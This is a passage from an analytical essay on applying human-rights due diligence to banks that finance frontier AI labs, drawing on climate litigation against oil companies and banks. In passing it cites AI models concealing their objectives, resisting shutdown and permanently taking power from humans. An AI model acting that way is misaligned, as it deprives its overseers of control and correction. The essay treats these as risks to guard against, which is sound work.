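That alliance no longer exists. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month. In April 2025, the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. In October, those still in the alliance voted to shut it down. A similar group for fund managers had suspended its activities in January, days after BlackRock left.

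American Republicans had accused such groups of colluding against fossil fuel companies in breach of competition law. Leaving did not change the banks' responsibilities under the UNGPs, and most said they would keep their own climate targets. BNP Paribas, for example, told shareholders in *AG 2026 questions écrites de Reclaim Finance* (2026) that its financing of gas production and refining had fallen by 64 percent between September 2022 and September 2025. But in the same document it declined to make new commitments on gas infrastructure, citing geopolitical uncertainty.

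Banks that finance frontier AI could form an alliance with far fewer members than the climate alliance. It would depend on Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led Anthropic's share sale and were among the first banks to leave the climate alliance. They could leave an AI alliance just as easily if membership became a political liability. A safety term in a loan agreement is more durable, because both the bank and the lab can enforce it whatever happens to the alliance.

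### What courts have required of oil companies

CCLI's *Global trends in climate change litigation* (2026) reports more than 3,600 climate cases filed since 1986, including 249 in 2025. Two cases against oil companies show how far European judges have been willing to go.

In 2021, a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its fuel. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned that order on November 12, 2024 (Mussi, *Is the Glass Half Full*, 2026). The appeal judges still treated protection from dangerous climate change as a human right, according to Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024). They held that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but could not determine by how much. They also doubted that an order covering customers' emissions would work,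 because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and competitors would sell it instead.

Milieudefensie took its case against Shell to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on May 22, 2026. Clark (2026), in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell’s duty to slash emissions*, reports that people involved described it as the first time a country's top court would consider a company's responsibility to cut emissions. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. In May 2026, Germany's highest civil court ruled on climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz and did not accept that courts have a role in setting companies' duties to cut emissions.

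A month later, a Paris court went further in a case against TotalEnergies under France's duty of vigilance law. Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026) summarizes the court's ruling that climate risks fall within the law and that the company's vigilance plan was incomplete because it left out emissions from customers' use of its products. TotalEnergies argued against including these emissions, but the judges reasoned that once a company extracts, refines and sells a barrel of oil, someone will inevitably burn it and release a determinable quantity of carbon dioxide.

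The judges wrote that the law requires each company to act on serious risks according to its own situation, but does not make companies answer for climate change as a whole, which results from all human activity since the industrial revolution. They gave TotalEnergies six months to add the missing emissions and suitable measures to its plan, but said a court could not dictate detailed measures or impose a target. The company has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The order applies in the meantime, and the case returns to court on January 21, 2027.

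The Paris court also cited the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025, which found that states could violate international law if they fail to protect the planet from climate change (Quell, 2026, *As temperatures soar, Paris court set to rule*). The opinion is not binding and imposes no duties on banks. But the International Court held that a state's duties include regulating private companies' emissions, so a government that left its banks' fossil fuel lending unregulated might have to defend that choice. National courts can also use the opinion to interpret their own laws, as the Paris court did.

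### The lawsuits against banks

Neither of the two main suits against banks has produced a ruling on what a bank must do. In February 2023, Notre Affaire à Tous, Les Amis de la Terre and Oxfam France sued BNP Paribas under the same French law. They want the bank to stop financing companies that develop new fossil fuel projects. Where it already owns shares in such a company, they want it to vote to stop the projects and to sell the shares if that fails. The Climate Litigation Database's *Notre Affaire à Tous Les Amis de la Terre, and Oxfam France* lists the case as pending.

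The TotalEnergies ruling helps these campaigners because it confirms that a vigilance plan must cover climate change, but it doesn't settle whether the plan must cover a bank's borrowers. BNP Paribas could argue that its connection to emissions is much less direct than an oil company's, because a barrel of oil will almost certainly be burned, whereas a borrower could spend a general loan on an oil field, a wind farm or its tax bill. That argument is weaker for a loan that finances a specific oil field.

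Milieudefensie sued ING in March 2025, six years after they reached their agreement through the NCP. Milieudefensie says that 30,000 people have joined the case and that ING is responsible for more than 260 million tons of carbon dioxide, about one and a half times the emissions of the Netherlands (TerraDaily). It wants ING to stop financing oil and gas companies that are developing new projects, and to cut its emissions in line with the pathways of the IEA and the UN's climate scientists. On its *Climate case* page, ING says it shares the goal but disagrees about how to reach it.

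On September 9, 2026, the Amsterdam District Court found all the claims admissible, as Milieudefensie (2026) announced, which means only that the case can proceed. The first order against Shell failed because there was no obvious percentage by which the company should cut its emissions, and the judges will face the same problem with a bank that has clients in dozens of industries. The demand that ING stop financing certain companies would avoid that problem, but ING could reply that other banks would lend to them instead.

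The newest case is against Bpifrance Assurance Export, a French export insurer. On December 1, 2026, Notre Affaire à Tous' *Bpifrance Assurance Export assignée en justice* (2026) announced a suit alleging that the insurer failed to assess climate and environmental impacts.

### How similar is catastrophic AI risk?

Climate change and catastrophic AI risk both threaten people who have no dealings with the companies involved. In both cases, much of the danger arises after a product leaves the company that made it. The table sets out the main differences.

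| | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Already harming people, and worse with each ton emitted | Has not happened, and could be sudden |
| Measurement | Tons of emissions and degrees of warming | Safety tests and expert judgment |
| Sources | Millions of companies and billions of consumers | A few frontier labs |
| Agreed limit | Well below 2°C, and 1.5°C if possible | None |
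| Link from product to harm | Almost certain for fossil fuels | Uncertain |
| One company's part | Usually a small share of the total | Possibly all of it |

The climate cases make it harder to argue that a harm is too widespread for human-rights standards to apply. The Dutch NCP, the UN experts and the Paris court all applied the standards, or a law that draws on them, without first identifying which people a particular company's emissions had hurt. A bank that excludes AI risk from its due diligence would therefore need a reason other than how widespread the harm could be.

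Due diligence on AI is easier in one respect, because a bank may have to assess thousands of borrowers for their emissions but only a few frontier labs. The labs would also find it harder to argue that their contribution is trivial. If Milieudefensie's figure for ING is annual, it is about 0.7 percent of the roughly 37 billion tons of carbon dioxide the world emits each year, and ING can say that the planet would warm almost as much without those emissions. The lab in the pathogen example could not call its contribution to the deaths trivial, but it could still argue that a rival would soon have released an equally dangerous model, much as the Hague appeal court thought competitors would take over Shell's trade.

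The link between product and harm is weaker for AI chips than for oil. A chipmaker could point out that the Paris court relied on the certainty that someone will burn oil, while almost no chip will ever help to make a pathogen. That would distinguish its case from TotalEnergies', but the standards would still cover AI risk, because due diligence applies to potential harms as well as certain ones. The court also gave the inherent link between product and harm as one of its reasons, but did not say that the law always requires such a link.

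### Can a bank calculate its financed AI risk?

The greatest difference is that AI risk has no unit equivalent to a ton of carbon dioxide. If a bank applied the same formula to a $3 billion loan to a lab worth $1 trillion, its share would be 0.3 percent. In the earlier ranking example, the expected number of people harmed was eight million, so the bank's share would be 24,000 people.

An oil company can calculate its emissions from its sales records, but the eight million was calculated from an invented probability. The formula could also make the bank look better as the danger grew. If the lab built a much more capable model and the lab's value doubled to $2 trillion, the bank's figure would fall to 12,000, even if the new model was more dangerous.

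Adding up the results across a portfolio would be just as misleading. Two companies that each emit a million tons do about twice as much damage as one. But two labs with half as many chips each might be safer than one large lab, because neither could train the most capable model, or more dangerous, because they would race each other.

A climate target also gives a bank time to correct its mistakes. If its financed emissions are too high in 2027, it can cut them faster in 2028, though the extra warming will last. If a lab releases a catastrophic model, its bank may have no chance to correct the mistake, and progress on annual targets in earlier years would not reduce the harm. Conditions that apply before a lab trains or releases a model therefore suit AI better than annual targets do.

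A bank could still measure its own conduct. The OECD guide mentions engagement targets, which commit an investor to raising climate concerns with a certain share of the companies it finances. A bank could report what share of its AI lending requires outside safety tests. If contracts covering $6 billion of its $10 billion in loans to frontier labs and their data centers required such tests, it would report 60 percent. That figure wouldn't measure the tests' quality, so the bank should also publish what the tests must include.

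The larger gap is that governments have never said what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept, so no counterpart to the IEA can work out a pathway for each lab. Banks may reasonably say that they should not set a limit themselves. But the Dutch NCP accepted the ING complaint before anyone had settled how to count financed emissions, and the complaint helped bring tools for counting them into use. ING did have the Paris goal to work toward, so its task was easier than that of a lab's lender today.

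Until governments agree on a limit, the TotalEnergies order is a better model for AI than the first order against Shell. A court that cannot set a percentage cut in measured emissions is unlikely to set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If the BNP Paribas suit succeeds, a court could more easily order a French bank to add to its vigilance plan reasonable measures covering its loans to frontier labs, and let the bank choose the measures.

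## Do future generations have rights that today's financiers must respect?

Climate change will hurt many people who have not been born yet, and so could an AI catastrophe whose effects last for centuries. The UNGPs do not mention future generations. In 2023 a group of human-rights experts published the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, under which people not yet born have the same rights as people alive today, and companies must respect those rights. The Principles are not law. If a bank followed them anyway, they would add little to its assessment of human extinction, because extinction would kill everyone alive, but they would add more to its assessment of a lasting loss of human control.

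### The Maastricht Principles

A group of seven, chaired by the South African law professor Sandra Liebenberg, drafted the 36 *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* at the end of an almost six-year process (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023). The document lists 58 endorsers, including one current and one former member of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. All signed in a personal capacity, and no government adopted the text. Maastricht University, whose human-rights center helped produce it, calls it an expert opinion.

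The Principles describe themselves as both a clarification of existing law and a "progressive interpretation and development" of it. They are awkward to rely on because they don't separate the rules courts already apply from those the drafters hope courts will adopt.

Principle 1 defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". This excludes children already born, though Principle 22 protects their right to be heard on behalf of those who come later. The two groups are easily confused in court, and Nolan argues in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* that unclear definitions have hampered lawsuits over the rights of both.

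Principle 6(e) treats valuing future lives less than present ones as discrimination. This rules out a common method in economics, discounting future harms by a fixed percentage a year. At 3 percent, a million deaths a century from now would count as about 52,000 deaths today. A bank could still discount its interest payments, because money received now can earn more money. It could also give a harm less weight because it was unlikely, but not because the victims would be born later.

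Under Principle 9 of the Maastricht Principles, states must take all reasonable steps to prevent harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern about future people's rights. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to go ahead, and it grows with the scale, scope and irremediability of the threat, which are also the three parts of severity in the UNGPs. The drafters' *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) confirms that Principle 9 applies beyond the environment.

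Under Principle 25, companies must not cause or contribute to harm to future generations' rights, and must carry out due diligence in "all their business relationships". The text does not name direct linkage as a separate tier, but a bank that was only linked to a lab would still have to examine that relationship. Basson and colleagues discuss parent companies, subsidiaries and suppliers under this principle, but not banks or investors. The closest rule on finance is Principle 26(c), which bars international financial institutions such as the World Bank from financing measures that impair future people's rights.

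The commentary also goes further than the UNGPs by arguing that companies must treat respect for human rights as a legal obligation, because states have a duty to ensure it. This is debatable, since a state's duty to regulate a bank does not bind the bank until the state regulates it.

### What governments and courts have accepted

Governments have been more cautious than the experts. At a summit in September 2024, world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which defines future generations much as the Maastricht Principles do. Its preamble refers to "our pledge to future generations", whereas the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from March of that year, had referred to "our obligations to future generations". The softer word probably suited governments that did not want new legal duties. The declaration is not a treaty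 and does not bind governments.

Courts have considered fairness between generations mainly in climate cases. In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated it as a principle that can guide the interpretation of existing rules but cannot override them. The court said states should give "due regard" to future generations' interests when they carry out their climate duties. The legal scholar Caroline Foster had already proposed a duty in those words, according to the University of Auckland's *Due Regard for Future Generations*.

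The UN General Assembly had asked the court what states owe to future generations. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, criticizes the judges for largely avoiding the question. Only the court's vice president, Julia Sebutinde, answered it directly, concluding that states do have obligations to future generations. Lawrence also worries that a state could meet the "due regard" test by declaring that it had considered the future and then changing nothing. A bank could likewise write in a loan file that it had considered the future, without changing its lending decision.

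The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its 2025 opinion. It saw an "emerging trend" toward recognizing future generations as holders of rights, and cited the Maastricht Principles. But it left unclear whether anyone could bring a claim on their behalf. The UN Human Rights Committee had left the same question open in 1982, in a complaint about toxic waste in Port Hope, Ontario. As of September 2026, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights had not yet given its opinion on climate change.

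These decisions concern states, so they would affect a bank only through national courts that draw on them, as the Paris court did in the TotalEnergies case.

### Can people who do not exist have rights?

A right normally belongs to someone. People who will be born in 2150 do not exist yet, so it is hard to see how they can hold rights now.

Today's financiers may have to respect the rights that future people will have, even if those people have no rights now. Suppose a factory seals a contaminated jar of baby food in January, a girl is born in March, and she eats from the jar in August. She has no rights in January, but by August she has a right not to be poisoned, and the factory's carelessness has violated it. A decision made today can likewise violate rights that people will hold once they exist, even if nobody knows who they will be. Basson and colleagues give the example of the residents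 of Mumbai at the end of 2180, whose basic rights we can foreseeably put at risk.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit identified a harder difficulty, the non-identity problem. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after enough generations, everyone alive may owe their existence to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that decisions about people who already exist don't have this effect.

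*Future generations* (Parfit, 1982) applied the problem to policies that use up resources or take risks with the environment. Suppose such a policy leaves people two centuries later with hard lives that are still worth living. Those people would never have been born under a more careful policy, so the careless one has not made any of them worse off. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for some particular person, the careless policy was not wrong. Parfit thought such a policy clearly could be wrong, and concluded that we need a broader theory of why such choices are wrong.

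Financing frontier AI could affect who is born, because a technology that changes where people work will also change which couples meet. If an impact is adverse only when it leaves people less able to enjoy a right than they would otherwise have been, a bank that helped bring about a bad future may have had no adverse impact on the people born into it, since they would not otherwise have existed.

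But a human right sets a minimum for everyone, whatever the alternative was. Consider a boy born into debt bondage on an estate where his parents met as bonded laborers. Without the bondage he would not exist, and his life may be worth living, but the estate's owner still violates his right to be free. This is probably the best reply for a human-rights standard. It is less convincing for a distant financier, because the owner could free the boy tomorrow, while the financier may never have had a way to give the same future person a better life.

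Some philosophers reply that we have duties to whoever will live in the future, but don't owe those duties to anyone in particular. For example, an engineer who designs a bridge to last a century should make it safe for whoever drives across it. This view avoids the non-identity problem, but a duty without a matching right may fall outside human-rights due diligence.

A bank could avoid both difficulties by relying on its responsibilities to people who are already alive. A girl born this year could live past 2100, and protecting her rights throughout her life would also protect many people born later. Living people also care what happens to their grandchildren and whether their language and culture survive. But this approach gives no direct weight to harms that begin after everyone now alive has died.

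### Do future people distract from present ones?

Some critics think lawyers should stop appealing to future generations. In *Against future generations*, published in the *European Journal of International Law*, the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys objected to how climate debates use the idea. He examined the language of sacrifice and legacy and the practice of discounting, and concluded that people who appeal to future generations seem to accept responsibility for an "abstract unformed future" while avoiding urgent responsibilities to people alive today.

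The journal published two replies in 2023. Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, drew on Indigenous law and environmental rulings to argue that thinking about future generations around the world is broader and more nuanced than Humphreys had suggested. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh had helped draft the Maastricht Principles, so she was also defending her own work. Peter Lawrence wrote the other, and Humphreys answered his critics in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023). More recently, Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, criticises the term "future generations" in environmental law for covering only some humans and leaving out other species.

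The Maastricht Principles partly address Humphreys's objection. Under Principle 7, states must remedy violations against people alive today and must not put disproportionate burdens on disadvantaged groups. Basson and colleagues argue that nobody can fulfill duties to future people while neglecting present ones, though they accept that the two will sometimes compete for resources.

The exchange was about climate change, but a bank that finances AI could make the mistake Humphreys describes. It might advertise its concern for people in 2200 while ignoring families who wrongly lost benefits because of a lab's model. A lab could also cite future people's interests to argue for less caution, since a cure found ten years sooner would help patients who have not been born yet.

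### If AI killed everyone

No known source applies the Maastricht Principles to the companies that finance or supply frontier AI, so applying them to a lab's bank requires inference. The nearest passage, Principle 17(m), is about states, which violate future generations' rights if they develop or use AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights. Basson and colleagues add that some forms of AI development may seriously threaten "human existence", but they write more about discrimination, unemployment and disinformation.

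Because the definition describes future generations as those that "will exist", it protects later generations from a disaster that leaves survivors but not from extinction. If AI killed 99 percent of people in 2035, the survivors' descendants would have claims, whereas if it killed everyone, there would be no later generation whose rights anyone had violated. Even in an extinction, the definition would still cover people who were born after the bank made its loan and were alive when the catastrophe came.

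Other principles partly fill the gap. Principle 8 makes each generation a trustee of the Earth for later ones, and Principle 9(b) calls for strong precaution against irreparable harm to the planet's ability to sustain human life. These fit AI imperfectly, because an AI-enabled pathogen could kill everyone and leave the Earth habitable. Principle 9(b) also covers humankind's "common biological and cultural heritage", which fits better because extinction would leave nobody to inherit it. The Inter-American Court's description of humanity as a community that endures over time could support the same argument.

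A bank hardly needs to settle whether future generations have rights, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, and that already puts it at the top for severity. Many people believe that the loss of all future lives would make extinction far worse, but that belief rests on the value of those lives, not on anyone's rights, so it falls outside the human-rights standards.

### If people lost control for good

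Suppose instead that AI systems permanently took political power from humans without killing anyone. People would still be born, so the definition would cover them. Under Principle 5(b) they would have civil and political rights and a right to self-determination, but could exercise few of them. Basson and colleagues also cite a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which stresses the importance of keeping AI under "meaningful human control".

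Counting future generations could change what a bank examines first. Suppose it can pay an outside expert to study only one of two dangers. The first is a 0.1 percent chance that someone uses the lab's model to make a pathogen that kills 100 million people. The second is a 0.01 percent chance of a lasting loss of control. The bank judges that losing political freedom is a tenth as grave as being killed. These figures are invented, but Basson and colleagues cite a UN projection of more than 10 billion births by the end of the century.

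| | Pathogen | Lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Living people affected | 100 million | 8 billion |
| Chance | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected number of living people affected | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Adjusted for how grave the harm is | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Adjusted number, adding 10 billion people born by 2100 | 100,000 | 180,000 |

The pathogen ranks first if the bank counts only living people, but the loss of control ranks first if the bank also counts people born by 2100. The last row slightly overstates the difference, because some of the 10 billion would live part of their lives before humans lost control, and the pathogen could harm later generations too.

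The calculation stops at 2100 only because the projection does. If the bank kept adding centuries, almost any permanent harm would eventually outrank any temporary one, and under Principle 6(e) it could not solve this by giving later people less weight. The bank could reasonably calculate both rankings and, if they differed, fund research on both dangers.

Under Principle 29, future people are victims if they face a "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk". According to Basson and colleagues, this excludes merely theoretical risks, but the harm does not have to be close in time. A bank might object that loss of control is too speculative to meet this standard, but that objection is weaker now that Anthropic has told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives.

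The Principles would apply more directly to a sovereign wealth fund than to a private bank. Under Principle 16, states must refrain from conduct if they should foresee that it will contribute to a substantial risk to future people's rights. A government fund's purchase of new shares in a lab is arguably the state's own conduct.

A fund or bank cannot consult people who will be born in 2150. Principle 22 suggests that guardians or ombudspersons should represent them, and a fund or bank could submit its ranking of risks to such an office for comment.

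The burden of proof in Principle 9(c) could change a loan's terms more than any estimate of how many people will live in the future. Suppose independent evaluators test whether a new model would resist being shut down, and the results are inconclusive. The lab can release the model if the loan requires only that the test take place, but if the loan puts the burden of proof on the lab, it must wait until it can show that the danger is small.

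Taken literally, the precautionary rule could stop frontier AI altogether, because no lab can prove that a model will never escape human control. Basson and colleagues make the rule stricter by arguing that economic costs can never override precaution when human rights are at risk. But Principle 9(a) requires only "all reasonable steps", so a bank could set a test that a careful lab can pass, such as agreement between two independent evaluators. The bank could justify this test without deciding whether unborn people have rights, because the same precaution protects people alive now.

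## Can human-rights due diligence handle a risk borne by everyone?

The UNGPs work best for harm to people whom a company can find and speak to, such as villagers who might lose their land to a plantation. Ruggie wrote that an assessment should reveal "the specific impacts on specific people". Catastrophic AI risk threatens everyone alive and may never hurt anyone, so an assessor has no particular people to look for. Companies can solve most of the problems this creates by interpreting the existing standards sensibly. But the standards provide no remedy for human extinction and set no acceptable level of extinction risk.

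### Is it harmful to impose a risk?

Suppose the lab in the pathogen example releases its model with weak safeguards and, by luck, nobody ever misuses it. Everyone's life goes as it would have without the model, so the lab's bank could argue that there was no adverse impact for it to be involved in.

That argument fails for due diligence, which covers potential impacts too. It is stronger for remedy, which the UNGPs expect only for impacts that have already occurred, so the lab owes no remedy if the risk never causes harm.

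Governments face a stricter rule. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, a 2018 interpretation of the right to life in the main treaty on civil and political rights, states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats". A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The committee cited its earlier finding that Zambia violated the right to life of Rodger Chongwe, a Zambian opposition politician whom police shot and wounded in 1997.

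By analogy, a lab might harm people simply by exposing them to a foreseeable danger. But the committee was interpreting the duties of states. The police also fired at a particular car, whereas the lab slightly raised the danger for eight billion people. If every small increase in danger violated someone's rights, ordinary activities such as running a bus service would violate them too.

The analogy works better for a near miss. Suppose police arrest a man at an airport who has used the model to make the pathogen and is about to release it. The other passengers would have been in much the same position as Chongwe. They may not need money, but they could reasonably expect a guarantee that the lab will fix its safeguards.

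### Who is the victim when everyone is at risk?

Courts usually expect a claimant to have been personally affected by the alleged wrong. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Four members also complained individually and supplied medical certificates. The court held that none of the four counted as a victim, including one who wore a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015.

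ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* explains that an individual had to show a "high intensity of exposure" to the effects of climate change. She also had to show a pressing need for individual protection because the state had not taken adequate measures to reduce the harm. The court set these tests partly to prevent people from suing on behalf of the general public.

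The association could proceed because it met a different test. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Pioneering Verdict*, it had to be, among other things, "genuinely qualified and representative" of people facing specific threats from climate change. It then won, partly because Switzerland had never quantified its national emissions limits. Sefkow-Werner, in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, points out that the court set a high threshold for the individuals but applied mostly formal criteria to the association.

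An individual who sued over catastrophic AI risk would probably do worse than the four women. To qualify as a victim, she would have to show that she was in more danger than her neighbors, which she could hardly do when the danger is so widespread. An association might have a better chance, though it would still have to identify a specific threat to the people it represents.

This test decides who may bring a case against a state in one court. A bank doing due diligence does not need a plaintiff before it can record that the lab's model threatens everyone's right to life. People can also file an NCP complaint without having been personally injured, as the campaigners against ING did.

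Human-rights law doesn't always require an individual victim. The UN Human Rights Committee says states should address "general conditions in society" that threaten life, such as industrial accidents, and plan for disasters such as massive cyberattacks. When a state wants to deport someone to a dangerous country, the committee does require the risk to be personal to them, except in the most extreme cases.

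### Does extinction come first, however unlikely?

Principle 24 ranks impacts by severity and does not mention likelihood. Taken literally, it would put extinction first however unlikely it was, so anyone who could imagine a way for a product to end humanity could make forced labor rank below it.

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* adds likelihood to the ranking of harms, but that helps less than it might seem. The table revisits the earlier choice between wrongful benefit cuts and a 0.1 percent chance of global catastrophe, showing which harm ranks first if that chance is instead one in a million or one in ten million.

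| Ranking method | 0.1% | One in a million | One in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| All four scores added | Catastrophe, 16 to 11 | Catastrophe, 16 to 11 | Catastrophe, 16 to 11 |
| Average severity × likelihood | Benefit cuts, 9.3 to 5 | Benefit cuts, 9.3 to 5 | Benefit cuts, 9.3 to 5 |
| Expected number of people harmed | Catastrophe, 8 million to 3,000 | Catastrophe, 8,000 to 3,000 | Benefit cuts, 3,000 to 800 |

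The thousandfold reduction does not change the order under any method. The five-point scale already gives a 0.1 percent chance its lowest score, so any smaller chance gets the same score. The expected number of people harmed by the catastrophe falls to 8,000, which is still more than the benefit cuts would harm. The order changes only in the last column, and no expert can reliably distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in ten million.

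A bank could deal with this by ranking only dangers that are reasonably foreseeable, which is the UN committee's test for states. It might require evidence beyond an imagined scenario, such as a failed safety test, a real incident or agreement among several independent experts. Catastrophic AI risk would qualify more easily than most remote dangers, since Anthropic has described it to its investors.

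The bank also need not spend its whole budget on the top-ranked danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and a safety clause would reduce it by a tenth. The clause would prevent 800 deaths on average. If human review halved the wrongful benefit cuts, it would spare 1,500 people from losing benefits. If the bank could afford only one, it might reasonably choose human review, even though losing a benefit is much less serious than dying.

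### Whom should a company consult?

Under Principle 18, a company should consult the people it may affect and deal with obstacles such as language. A company that plans to build a dam can hold a meeting in the valley it will flood, but no lender can hold one with all eight billion people when everyone bears the risk.

When a company can't consult affected people directly, Ruggie suggested reasonable alternatives, such as consulting credible independent experts, human-rights defenders and others from civil society. The OECD adds trade unions. A lab's lender could therefore consult biosecurity researchers and independent evaluators. These experts could tell the lender whether the lab's safeguards work, but they have no authority to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf.

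The lender could survey a random sample to learn more about what the public would accept. About 1,000 people give a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, whether they represent Belgium or the whole world, because the size of a large population hardly affects a survey's accuracy. A lab's financiers could pay for a panel of that size from many countries, let its members question experts who disagree, and ask the members what safeguards they would want before a release.

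The panel should include enough people from countries with few hospitals. Companies should pay special attention to vulnerable groups, and a pathogen that threatened everyone would probably kill a larger share of people there. The organizers would struggle to recruit people in countries where pollsters can't work freely.

Even a well-run panel could only advise the bank. The UNGPs call for "meaningful consultation" but don't give the people consulted a veto. If 70 percent of the panel opposed the release, the bank could still lend, provided it had taken their objections seriously. People in the flooded valley may at least be able to vote against the politicians who approved the dam, but a family in Kenya can't vote against the politicians who set American AI policy.

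### Can companies arrange remedy in advance?

Remedy is meant to restore people to the situation they would have been in without the harm. Nobody can do that for the dead, and after human extinction nobody would be left to receive an apology. A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors and bereaved families, and companies could set money aside for them beforehand.

Insurance is one way to do this. American nuclear operators must insure their plants and share the cost of a large accident at any of them, an arrangement that makes roughly $16 billion available. A lender could require a lab to buy insurance before it releases a frontier model. Because the insurer would have its own money at stake, it would probably want to read the safety tests, which might help prevent harm.

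A compensation fund for harm caused by AI could collect money from suppliers, such as cloud providers and chipmakers, as well as from labs. The international funds for oil spills from tankers collect money from companies that receive oil by sea, and pay victims when the shipowner's insurance isn't enough. Victims could claim from an AI fund without first proving which companies had contributed to the harm.

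A bond would put the lab's own money at risk. American coal companies must post one before they mine, and they get it back after restoring the land. A lab could deposit $10 billion before a release and recover it after five years without a serious incident.

None of the three arrangements could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Suppose each death calls for $5 million in compensation. If a pathogen killed 10,000 people, the total would be $50 billion, which a large industry fund might be able to pay. If it killed 100 million, the total would be $500 trillion, about four times what the world produces in a year. Liability law has the same limit. A lab worth $1 trillion could pay only 0.2 percent of that sum, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful.

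A bond would also do little to deter the lab's managers from risking extinction, because they would lose everything in that case anyway. It would work better if the lab forfeited part of it for earlier, observable conduct, such as hiding a failed test or releasing a model before evaluators had finished. The bond would then help prevent harm even when compensation was impossible.

A lab might also think that paying its premium entitles it to take risks, so the lender should keep its safety terms even if the lab is fully insured.

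### When hundreds of lenders each do a little

Suppose 400 lenders each provide $250 million of a $100 billion loan to the lab. Each can say, probably correctly, that without its loan the lab would soon have found the money elsewhere. If a lender contributes to the harm only when the harm would not have happened without its money, then none of the 400 contributed, although together they provided the entire loan.

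A small percentage can also represent a large harm. In the original ranking example, the expected number of people harmed was eight million. If the whole danger depended on this loan, each lender's equal share would be 20,000 people. That figure is much too rough for comparing banks, but it is hard to call trivial.

The OECD accepts that a company can contribute to a harm "in combination with" others, which fits this case well, but it excludes trivial contributions. An NCP could reconcile the two by asking whether a lender's contribution was trivial in itself, not whether it was small compared with those of the other 399. No NCP is known to have adopted this reading, and the banks would contest it.

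Ruggie's continuum between linkage and contribution makes it easier to distinguish the lenders, because it depends on what each of them did. Suppose they behaved as follows:

- The lead bank insisted on a launch date that left no time for safety tests. It encouraged the harm, so it contributed.
- Sixty lenders hired an expert and made the lab agree to outside tests, which the lab then secretly skipped. They are only linked to the harm.
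- The other 339 asked only whether the lab could repay. They should have known about the danger and did nothing, which moves them toward contribution.

The continuum doesn't fully solve the problem, because under OHCHR's criterion a contributor must have made the harm more likely, and each of the 339 lenders will deny that it did. The best reply is that they could have acted together. The lab could hardly have ignored 339 lenders asking for the same test, even if it could ignore questions from one. If an NCP considered only what each lender could have achieved alone, all of them would escape responsibility for a shared failure.

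The resulting bill might be affordable. Suppose the harm came to $50 billion and a mediator assigned a tenth of it to the lead bank and the 339 careless lenders. An equal split would be about $14.7 million each, or 6 percent of each loan, though the lead bank should pay more. OHCHR suggests that when a project has many financiers, it may be most practical for a bank to defer to a single remedy process.

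This difficulty affects remedy much more than due diligence. Direct linkage has no minimum size, so all 400 lenders should have examined the lab.

### Do AI's benefits count?

A company may do a lot of good, but under the commentary to Principle 11 this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights". For example, a bank that finances a reckless lab can't make up for it by donating to vaccine research.

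It is less clear what to do about the benefits of the dangerous model itself, which might also help doctors find new treatments. The OECD suggests that a company consider an AI system's benefits when it decides how to reduce a risk. Suppose one filter blocks every question about biology, while another blocks only questions about making pathogens and is almost as safe. The benefits to doctors are a good reason to choose the second filter, but they do not justify releasing the model with no filter.

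One purpose of the rule against offsetting is to stop companies from sacrificing some people for the benefit of others. A mining company can't justify poisoning one village by providing jobs in another. People don't share the danger and benefits of a frontier model equally, which weakens the argument that nobody is sacrificed when everyone shares both. Neither a 70-year-old woman with heart disease nor her healthy granddaughter has agreed to a small risk of catastrophe in return for a faster cure, but the grandmother might gladly accept it while the granddaughter might refuse.

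Some investors may say they are backing the safer lab. Suppose that without their money, a careless rival would lead the field and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 percent. With their money, the careful lab leads and the chance is 0.8 percent, including 0.3 percentage points from that lab's own models. If these figures are right, the investors have reduced the total risk of catastrophe for the same people their lab endangers, which is different from offsetting harm with an unrelated good.

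Those investors are still linked to the danger from the careful lab's models, so they should press the lab to reduce it. They can use the comparison with other labs to decide whether to invest or leave, but not as a reason to skip the safety tests, which are among the best evidence of which lab is careful. The backers of every lab can make a similar argument, and if they all act on it, the labs will have more money to race each other.

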